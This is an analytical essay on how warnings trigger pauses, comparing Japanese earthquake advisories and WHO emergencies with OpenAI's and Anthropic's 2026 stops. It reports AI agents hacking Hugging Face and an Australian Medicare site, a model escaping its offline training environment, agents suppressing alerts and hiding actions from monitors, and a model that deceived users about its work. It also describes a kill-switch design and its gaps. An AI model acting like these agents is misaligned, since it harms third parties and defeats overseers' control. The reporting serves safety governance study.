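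Japan has since used a related system for its northern Pacific coast twice, on 8 December 2025 and 20 April 2026. Each time, the stated chance of a great earthquake rose from 0.1% to 1% for a week. *Earthquake Advisory* (2026) reports that the second advisory covered 182 municipalities and that the Cabinet Office asked residents there to be ready to leave quickly and to carry essentials such as medication. If all the stated figures are right, the chance that no great earthquake would follow any of the three advisories within its week was about 98%. Three quiet weeks are therefore almost no evidence of whether the figures are right, although the public may well start to treat the advisories as false alarms.

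In November 2026 the panel assessed a smaller earthquake under Shizuoka prefecture, in the middle of the old Tokai zone. The Indian Express' *22 injured as magnitude 5.7 earthquake hits central Japan* (2026) reported at least 22 injuries. The panel found no sign that a Nankai Trough earthquake had become more likely. According to News On Japan's *Major Earthquake Could Strike Japan at Any Time*, Hirata went further, saying that the earthquake "will not lead to a Nankai Trough megaquake", though he added that one could still happen at any time. His first claim is more certain than the panel's finding supports. Even experts who have carefully explained a small probability can revert to yes-or-no answers when they speak to the press.

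The normal weekly chance of one in 1,000 is also disputed. It comes from an official estimate that a Nankai Trough earthquake had a 70–80% chance of happening within 30 years. A column in The Japan Times (2020), whose author had disclosed the minutes of the experts' discussions, reported that seismologists considered this estimate "scientifically problematic" and had proposed a lower one, which disappeared from the official summary. In September 2025 the government published two ranges from different models, 60–90% or higher and 20–50%, according to Nippon.com's Russian-language overview (2026). Spread evenly over 30 years, the lower range gives a weekly chance of between one in 7,000 and one in 2,300. An advisory might then mean that the danger has risen tenfold or more, rather than about threefold, as the 70–80% estimate implies.

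### The WHO's health emergencies

The WHO cannot count past epidemics in the same way, so it depends more on judgement. Its main alarm is the public health emergency of international concern, which the International Health Regulations of 2005 define as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition doesn't specify a number of cases or a probability.

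A country that detects a worrying outbreak asks four questions: whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it is likely to spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The Director-General can then convene an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The committee advises, but the Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency, after also considering the affected country's information and the scientific evidence. A declaration comes with temporary recommendations, which do not bind governments and which lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them.

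| Outbreak | Early notice to the WHO | Committee first met | Declaration | Days from notice to declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 6 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 June 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 |

By the time of the Ebola declaration, countries had reported more than 900 deaths. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had said in June that the epidemic was out of control. Senior WHO officials had discussed a declaration that month but worried about angering the affected countries and harming their economies, according to internal emails that the Associated Press later obtained. The WHO had also faced accusations of overreacting to the 2009 influenza pandemic, which turned out milder than many had feared. The committee could not have acted sooner,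 because the Director-General did not convene it until August.

The committee met within about three weeks for COVID-19, but its members disagreed. On 23 January several of them thought it was too early to declare an emergency, given the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision, and the committee asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Mogi had made the same complaint about the Tokai law. Over the following week the number of confirmed cases rose from under 600 to more than 7,700. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have made the declaration by 22 January. But the panel also called February 2020 a lost month, because many governments waited to see what would happen even after the declaration. An earlier declaration might therefore have achieved little.

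In July 2022 the WHO's emergency committee on mpox, a viral disease that was spreading in dozens of countries, could not reach a consensus. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that nine members had opposed declaring an emergency and six had supported it. He declared one anyway, the first time a Director-General had done so without an emergency committee's recommendation. The WHO published the arguments on both sides, so outsiders could see the objections he had overruled. Under majority rule there would have been no declaration, though he might have been wrong to make one.

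Countries agreed in June 2024 to add a second level, the pandemic emergency, which took effect in September 2025. It applies to a communicable disease that meets the older definition and has spread widely or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also threaten to overwhelm health systems and cause substantial social or economic disruption, and it must require faster and better-coordinated international action. The new level is above the existing one, whereas the committee in January 2020 had wanted a level below the existing one that officials could use while they were still unsure.

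### What AI developers could borrow

Both histories support having more than two levels, so that weak evidence can still lead to a limited response, as it did when Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards in 2025. Under the pause rule from earlier, responding to a one-in-300 chance is worthwhile only if the harm the response avoids is at least 300 times the harm it causes. Slowing a train or checking an escape route could easily meet that test. In the government's worst case, prompt evacuation cuts estimated tsunami deaths from more than 200,000 to about 90,000. Closing every school and bank in the region probably would not meet the test. For an AI developer, the first level might mean monitoring a training run more closely, and a higher level, requiring stronger evidence, might mean stopping it.

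Differences in disruption may not explain why Japan has used the advisories but never used the Tokai declaration, because the two systems also had different triggers. The declaration required a slow slip that may never have occurred, while the advisories follow large earthquakes, which do occur. The Ebola emails are better evidence that people delay a declaration when they expect it to be disruptive.

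A time limit solves a problem that the Tokai law created, because officials can lift an advisory without proving that the danger has gone. It also makes the advisory easier to issue, since everyone knows roughly how much disruption it will cause.

The case for a single named decider is weaker. Leaving the decision to one person broke the deadlock over mpox, but it also let the Ebola outbreak run for months without a meeting. The Tokai law named the prime minister as the decider, but an alarm also had to get past the agency, the committee, the director general and the cabinet. If each of these five independently passed on 90% of true alarms, only 59% would reach the public. Alarms therefore need to reach a named decider in few steps, and perhaps experts need the power to call a meeting without the decider's permission. Naming a person at least shows outsiders whom to hold responsible, unlike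 Google DeepMind's reference to an "appropriate governance function".

The evidence on publishing experts' reasons is clearer. Seismologists doubted the official earthquake figure, but the public learned this only because a journalist disclosed the minutes. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the WHO kept the names of most of its committee members secret until the emergency was over, which made it harder to answer claims that the members had ties to drug companies. By 2022 the WHO was publishing the arguments against its own decision.

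### Where the comparison breaks down

Earthquake committees assess a hazard that does not depend on who pays them and does not change when it is measured. An AI model may behave differently during a test, and most of the people who judge it work for its developer. The WHO is the closer parallel because it relies on reports from governments that may suffer if it declares an emergency. Its delays are therefore probably a better guide than Japan's advisories to what will happen inside AI companies.

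The danger of another great earthquake falls quickly while people wait. Of the seven great earthquakes that followed another within a week, six came in the first three days. Ten more came later in the first three years, and the government tells people to stay prepared after an advisory ends. A dangerous AI model, by contrast, is just as dangerous after a week on a company's servers, so a fixed pause helps only if people use the time to test the model or repair its safeguards.

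The most important difference is that an AI developer can halt its own model, even if a rival carries on, whereas a government cannot stop the hazard it is warning about. A Tokai declaration could have moved people to safety but not prevented the earthquake, and declaring a health emergency can slow an outbreak but not end it by itself. A developer can therefore justify stopping on weaker evidence than a government would need to close a region, provided the stop is no more disruptive relative to the harm at stake.

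## What set off the pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped work on a model or held one back, and incidents set off more of these stops than capability thresholds did. The first table shows what came before each stop. It gives both the date of the order and the date the company made it public, because the two were sometimes weeks apart.

| What stopped | What came first | Order | Announcement | Time from event to order |
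|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos | Worry about its hacking ability | February | 7 April | Unknown |
| OpenAI: internal use of a model for long tasks | Unwanted actions by the model | By 20 July | 20 July | Unknown |
| OpenAI: research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Break-in at Hugging Face, mid-July | July | By 18 August | Probably about a week |
| OpenAI: training of models meant for release | The break-in and early Astra results | Apparently by 4 August | 18 August | About three weeks at most |
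| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | The same | By 18 August | 18 August | Unknown |
| OpenAI: Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Test results, early August | 6 or 7 August | 7 August | A few days |
| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | A model reached an outside chatbot on 20 September | 20 September | 21–27 September | Under three hours for the run, the same day for the rest |
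| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests | By 28 September | 28 September | Unknown |
| Anthropic: first stage of training its next model | No incident | By 26 October | 26 October to investors, 30 November in an essay | No event to count from |
| Anthropic: general release of new advanced models | Filters against misuse not yet good enough | By 30 November | 30 November | Unknown |

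The second table shows how far each stop reached and what ended it.

| What stopped | What went on | Condition for resuming | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos release | Use by a chosen group of companies, from April | Left to Anthropic | February to June |
| Model for long tasks | Unknown | New tests and monitoring | Limited access was back by 20 July |
| Research runs, July | Runs without code or internet tools | A check of each job | Varied by job |
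| Training for release, August | Product work and most research | Stronger security and wider monitoring | Two weeks |
| Largest training run | Smaller runs and tests | More evidence of alignment | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Astra work | Astra jobs that met the new rules | Moving each job to a more secure environment | Many jobs still stopped on 18 August |
| Most capable models, September | Work on less capable models | Repairs and simulated attacks | 11 days |
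| GPT-6.1 Astra release | Plans to train further models from the same base | None, because OpenAI cancelled the release | Permanent |
| Anthropic's next model | Sale and updating of existing models | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety progress | At least six weeks, to January |
| Anthropic's new advanced models | The same | Better filters against misuse | No end date |

The two companies ordered all of these stops themselves. OpenAI wrote "we paused" in its posts without naming an officer, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended a stop or an executive ordered one without a recommendation.

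### OpenAI's stops in July

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how small incidents led the company to pause internal use of a model trained for long tasks. While staff were trying it out, the model failed in ways that pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access and turned the failures into new tests. It also began to monitor whole sequences of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to a result nobody would have approved. It then restored access for a limited group.

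In this case, the missing test came from the incidents. Such a test at least corresponds to something a model has actually done, though it will probably be better at catching a repeat of the same failure than a new one.

The break-in at Hugging Face was much more serious. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had made them less likely to refuse. OpenAI says the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. A week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

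OpenAI then stopped its strongest models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI says it did this "immediately following" the incident. But it first had to learn that its own models were involved, so about a week probably passed between the break-in and the order. The information that prompted the order came through the victim, so it depended on the victim noticing something was wrong.

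OpenAI ended the pause in stages. It restored a limited and more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining jobs one by one. Some resumed under the new controls and others needed further changes. This is slower for the researchers than a single restart date, but one badly secured job doesn't hold up the others, and nobody has to declare the whole system safe at once.

### The two-week training pause in August

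On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weak points and extend its monitoring. It was still holding off on its largest planned reinforcement learning run because it first wanted to use smaller runs and tests to check how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

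The announcement attributes the added urgency to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks. These two reasons concern different models, since Astra was not involved in the break-in.

Judging by the dates, the break-in seems to have mattered more than the Astra conclusion in starting the pause. If the two-week pause was over by 18 August, it had begun by 4 August. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests. That was too late to start the pause, though the first test results may have contributed and the conclusion may have affected how long the pause lasted.

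OpenAI's executives gave other explanations. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI was slowing its training because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Altman's remark, thinks this may have been the main reason.

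These accounts are compatible, because a company can have several reasons to stop, but some are easier to check than others. Hugging Face could confirm that someone had broken in, while nobody outside OpenAI could confirm how misaligned its unreleased models were or how much misalignment the company would have tolerated without the break-in.

The pause was narrower than some headlines suggested. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that product work, most deployment and most research continued. Still, the pause seems to have been a real sacrifice. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, said that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race". OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had come at great cost and delayed its research. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the break-in had probably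 cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the cost of the delay.

The pause also led to a new rule for stopping individual runs. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to prove that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, work can continue only if somebody shows that the alert is wrong, so doubt or disagreement among the three teams leads to a stop. This reverses the burden of proof in most frameworks, which require somebody to show that a danger exists, or at least that nobody can rule it out, before work stops. OpenAI can apply such a strict rule because it covers a single run, and restarting one run is far less disruptive than delaying a model.

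### Astra's path from a stop to a release

OpenAI's pause of some work on its Astra model is the clearest case in 2026 of a written threshold leading to a stop. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It published this conclusion the day after reaching it. It also paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model for dangerous actions wherever it acted as an agent, including in training.

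Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the *Preparedness Framework*. That seems slightly too strong, because the requirement applies to a model that "reaches" the Critical level, and OpenAI had only said Astra might have reached it. OpenAI applied the rule early, as it had with the High level for ChatGPT agent in 2025, but this time it stopped some of its own work instead of only adding filters to a product.

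The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to slow down because of what its own AI could do. This is doubtful if holding back a release counts as slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared the model's hacking ability. The claim is more plausible if it covers only slowdowns in a company's internal work.

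On 18 August, OpenAI had still not moved many of its research jobs to environments that met the new standard. It moved safety and alignment work first, which is sensible because a pause can last longer if it also stops the people studying the problem.

On 1 September, 25 days after its first statement, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It had stopped work because of an earlier, weaker finding, but it released the model later that month.

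The Critical level requires safeguards, but not necessarily a halt. In early August OpenAI was running many Astra jobs without those safeguards, so it had to stop them. By September it judged that its safeguards were adequate, so the higher rating no longer required a halt. The outcome depended on the adequacy of the safeguards, which OpenAI also judged for itself.

### The stop on 20 September

Six weeks after the first statement on Astra, a model in a training run found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish account of OpenAI's technical report, gives the times:

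| Time on 20 September | What happened | Minutes since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | The model received an answer from outside | |
| 10:02 | The monitoring system raised its highest-priority alert | 12 |
| 10:05 | A human reviewer acknowledged the alert | 3 |
| 12:34 | Staff shut the run down by hand | 149 |

The run therefore continued for two hours and 44 minutes after the model got out, and staff knew of the alert for all but the first 15 minutes. Under the August rule, they had until about 10:32 to show that the alert was false. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the failure of the automatic stop caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff apparently doubted that the run had to stop because it was still going.

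Later the same day, OpenAI extended the pause to training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Press accounts differ on when and why this happened. Singh's Reuters report, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the incident to 2 September. OpenAI's statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives 20 September. The Reuters date is probably a mistake, since the later date also fits the length of the pause. From 20 September to 1 October is 11 days, while a pause from 2 September would have lasted 29.

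The cause is easy to confuse with other events. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ covered the incident alongside attempts by OpenAI's agents to get into several US government websites, but treated the two as separate. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* traces the decision to train without the internet to the Hugging Face break-in.

According to OpenAI's statement, in the months before the pause the company had removed live internet access from the training of its strongest models and built an "offline world" of saved web pages for them to use. The July break-in helps explain that change. OpenAI paused training to strengthen its containment after a model found a way out of the offline world on 20 September. The statement does not give the government websites as a reason for the pause.

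Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents attack its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape their restricted environments and in some cases reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and tightened its network restrictions. It said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors".

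OpenAI was therefore claiming only that escape would be difficult for a model or that the monitors would detect it. No one may be able to honestly claim more, because a search for weak points can never show that none remain. But the claim relies heavily on people acting once the monitors detect something, and on 20 September people had taken two and a half hours to act.

Outsiders learned of the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, so they had no chance beforehand to dispute OpenAI's judgement that the repairs were good enough. OpenAI says it will keep training offline until improvements in its safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget points out that OpenAI did not describe those improvements.

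### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. This decision was separate from the training pause, which did not affect that model.

The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that the new model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was more deceptive and did not always tell users honestly what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI has discarded this version but hopes to use the same base model for further training.

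Comparing a new model with the previous one avoids some of the problems with thresholds, because people only have to agree that the new model deceives more than the old one, not how much deception is too much. But this test cannot show that the old model was safe enough, and a developer could pass it every time with models that were each as bad as the last.

Altman told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Both explanations can be true, because a model that misreports its own work is unsafe and also a poor product. For the same reason, the decision is only weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers liked. In the pause rule, C is small when the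 product would have disappointed people anyway.

Mowshowitz argued at the time that Anthropic was far enough ahead to hold back its strongest models until about the end of the year. He asked for no announcement or commitment, partly because competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law.

### Anthropic's delays

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article by Tech Trenches, cites an October post on X about Anthropic's longest known delay. In the post, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, and that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The public had known since April that access to Mythos was limited, but did not learn how much of the lead Amodei thought Anthropic had lost until October.

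In November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, until January. Scripps News reports that Anthropic is using the extra time to move technical staff to security and alignment work and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights. At the same time, Anthropic announced a pause on general release, which Tech Trenches reports applies to some newer models until the company has better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse.

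No incident prompted the training delay. Amodei said he wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. In his essay, Amodei describes the present as the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", in which AI is surpassing human abilities in one field after another. This is a reason to slow down in general, but it does not explain why the delay should begin in November or last six weeks.

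Anthropic had some relevant evidence. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, it had disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations. More recently, METR had examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought help from AI was a large part of the reason.

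This finding is very close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. It does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because METR compared this year with last year, when AI was already helping. But it would have been a reasonable ground for a pause, and easier to check than a wish to meet a higher standard.

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic said in its 26 October filing for a stock-market listing that it had "recently" chosen to delay training a new base model for more than a month. The decision therefore came at least 35 days before the essay that made it widely known. In the filing, Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to investors, warning that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

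Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic alone will decide whether its security and alignment work is good enough. The filing partly answers this objection because a false statement in it would carry legal risk, and even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. But the filing does not establish how long the delay is or whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November.

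It is also hard to judge how much the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, so customers still got new products. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, which may mean investors were not worried. However, many already knew of the delay from the filing, and index funds had to buy the stock that day.

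Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The restart therefore depends on results as well as a date, which is better than a fixed pause if the company applies that condition strictly. Anthropic has also said it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

### Which triggers led to which stops

Only one of the ten stops, the one on Astra in early August, clearly followed from a capability threshold. The others had these triggers:

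| Trigger | Stops |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Astra work |
| Incident | Internal use of the model for long tasks, research runs in July, all work on the most capable models in September |
| Incident and test results together | Training for release in August, the largest planned run |
| Test result without a threshold | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Discretion | Mythos, Anthropic's next model, Anthropic's new advanced models |

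Mythos is the hardest case to classify. Anthropic made a decision about access based on its view of what the model could do, which presumably rested on tests, but it did not announce that the model had crossed a threshold.

Incidents led to the fastest broad stops. This fits the pause rule, because an incident can settle much of the argument about p. Before 20 September, someone at OpenAI might have put the chance that a model would escape at 1%, and a colleague at 20%. Afterwards they both knew that the restrictions had failed, and could disagree only about how much it mattered. An incident also makes stopping easier to defend to a board or to investors, but relying on incidents means that something has to go wrong first.

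Discretion was the only trigger that did not need a harmful event or a bad test result. But without an event to count from, nobody can say whether a discretionary pause came in time. Discretionary pauses could also be more common than the table shows, because a company can delay a training run without telling anyone. It would probably have to explain itself if it broke into someone else's systems.

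A court or a government could also order a stop. In late September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had safeguards approved by a third party. He argued that OpenAI had described its technology as a threat to humanity's survival and had asked the government to restrain it. Mowshowitz was unsure the case had merit and thought Uthmeier was conflating several issues. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on industry-wide policies. Under such an order, the developer would no longer decide when to pause, but a judge would have to interpret the same disputed evidence.

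### How OpenAI carries out an order to stop

An order has no effect until something prevents the model from producing more output. After the failure in September, OpenAI built a system called Control Room, which it announced on 9 November and uses across its research infrastructure. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or a test. The job's code asks Control Room for a unique identification number. If a model will act as an agent in the job, the job must also have an approved safety case.
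2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission, and produces the output if it does.
4. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitoring system sends Control Room an instruction with the job's number.
5. Control Room records the job as terminated and refuses all its later requests.

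The engine stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds of the instruction. The delay occurs because the engine handles too many requests to check permission for each one, so it briefly relies on stored permissions. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

OpenAI put the control in the inference engine because research jobs vary widely and their code changes often. If each job contained its own stopping mechanism, a researcher could leave it out or break it by accident. The engine has far fewer versions, and every job has to go through one of them to get output, so the control doesn't depend on the job's own code.

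An outage of Control Room also blocks all requests until the service returns, so an ordinary technical fault can halt research, but an attacker cannot keep a model running by disabling the system. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this already applied in November to research on the strongest models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system.

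The system's design limits what it can stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the rest of a job may keep running after Control Room cuts off the model. Code the model has already written might therefore finish running. The system also doesn't cover OpenAI's public products, though the company has other ways to take those models down.

More importantly, the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the instruction. If the reviewer on 20 September had used Control Room on acknowledging the alert at 10:05, the model would have stopped less than 16 minutes after it got out, instead of 164. But nearly all of the delay came after the alert, when staff were unsure whether to stop the run, and Control Room would have saved little time if they had still spent two and a half hours deciding.

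OpenAI partly avoids this problem by letting the monitoring system give the instruction without waiting for a person. Whether this works depends on how often the monitor is wrong. Stopping one job costs little, so it can be worthwhile even on very weak evidence. If losing a job costs $10,000 and a serious escape would cost $10 million, the pause rule justifies a stop whenever the chance of such an escape is above 0.1%. But if the monitor stops too many harmless jobs, researchers may press for a less sensitive setting. OpenAI has not published how often Control Room has stopped a job, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

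## How triggers fail or come too late

OpenAI's Control Room can stop a model within 35 seconds of an instruction, but someone has to notice the breach before giving that instruction. Staff may notice a warning and not report it, or report it to leaders who carry on anyway. If the leaders do act, they may stop the wrong work. If they often stop work for no good reason, people may ignore the next warning.

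### Breaches that developers found late

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent turned to the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

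| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the site | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the security flaw | 88 |
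| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government told the public | 97 |

Press reports often say that OpenAI took 84 days to tell the agency, counting from the American date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email.

OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed billions of training and test runs after the break-in at Hugging Face. It then waited at least 29 days to tell Australia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on OpenAI's account, the company wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed report. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI had a lot to investigate: it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times.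 But a short warning in August would have let the agency start fixing the flaw a month earlier.

The first 54 days probably mattered more for a pause. The agent broke into the Medicare site 20 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If OpenAI had noticed this in June, it would have known that its agents could get into other people's systems, and it could have stopped similar work before July.

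Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems also missed the breach, and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why. Hugging Face raised the alarm when it was the victim in July, but developers can't count on every victim to do so.

Google and Meta have disclosed similar breaches. On 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, Google said that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a test of its cyber abilities in May, 110 to 140 days earlier. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company. It said that a faulty setting in a test run by Irregular, a security start-up, had given the model internet access.

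KTVU lists both cases but does not give the date of Meta's breach or say when either company found out. Outsiders need to know when a developer discovered a breach to tell whether better monitoring would help it notice sooner or a reporting deadline would help get the breach disclosed sooner. Some developers disclosed breaches only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. On 16 September, OpenAI published a new disclosure framework, promising to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

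Better monitoring may not be enough if models can interfere with it, because a lack of alerts is then weak evidence of safety. OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In their pilot review, METR and Redwood Research also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

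### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He mainly alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without enough protection. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that:

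- OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.
- OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.
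- Groups of its agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.
- OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If true, this could explain why warnings that staff noticed did not reach anyone who could order a pause.

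The phrase "ignored or missed" covers two different failures. OpenAI needed better monitoring if staff missed the signs, and better rules for reporting and acting on them if staff saw the signs but ignored them. Separate evidence shows that staff saw at least one sign, because on-call staff reviewed an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. But the state will have to show more than one mistaken judgement by on-call staff to prove that the company had a culture of suppressing warnings.

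IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out that the figure of 80 incidents does not mean 80 successful attacks. The state says OpenAI had made 27 of the incidents public, about a third, by the time of the suit. The rest may be less serious, but outsiders can't check this without the details that OpenAI has allegedly withheld.

Incidents can also look less serious when each team sees only its own. If ten teams each see eight incidents over six months, each team sees just over one a month and may reasonably treat each one as a glitch. The company as a whole has about three a week, which looks much more like a reason to stop, but only someone who receives all the reports would know that.

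OpenAI responded in a press statement that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It cited a technical report, an independent report, notices to affected organisations and stronger safeguards. It also said that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

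OpenAI has a point about being singled out, since Google, Meta and Anthropic have reported similar breaches. But the passages the press quoted mostly concern what OpenAI did after July and do not address the claim that staff had ignored warnings before then.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and to fine each defendant $2,500 for every violation. The fines would total $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, but it could count violations differently and reach a much larger figure. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the fines.

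### Why a company may not act on a warning

The right people can receive a warning and still not act on it. KPBS reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. The monitoring OpenAI later made compulsory adds about 20% to computing costs, so it would have slowed research. OpenAI says it had underestimated what the model could do, but a company has less reason to question a low estimate of the danger when acting on a higher one would be expensive.

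Competition makes acting on a warning harder still. Consider two equally advanced companies, A and B, that are each deciding whether to pause for six months. The figures are invented, and assume that:

- a company that pauses loses $1 billion in delayed income
- if only one company pauses, the other takes $3 billion worth of business from it
- each company that carries on creates a risk that costs both of them $2 billion, through accidents, lawsuits or harsher laws.

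If A pauses alone, it loses $1 billion in delayed income, $3 billion to B and $2 billion from the risk that B creates, or $6 billion in total. B gains $3 billion and loses $2 billion, so it ends up $1 billion ahead. The table gives all four outcomes in billions of dollars.

| | B pauses | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
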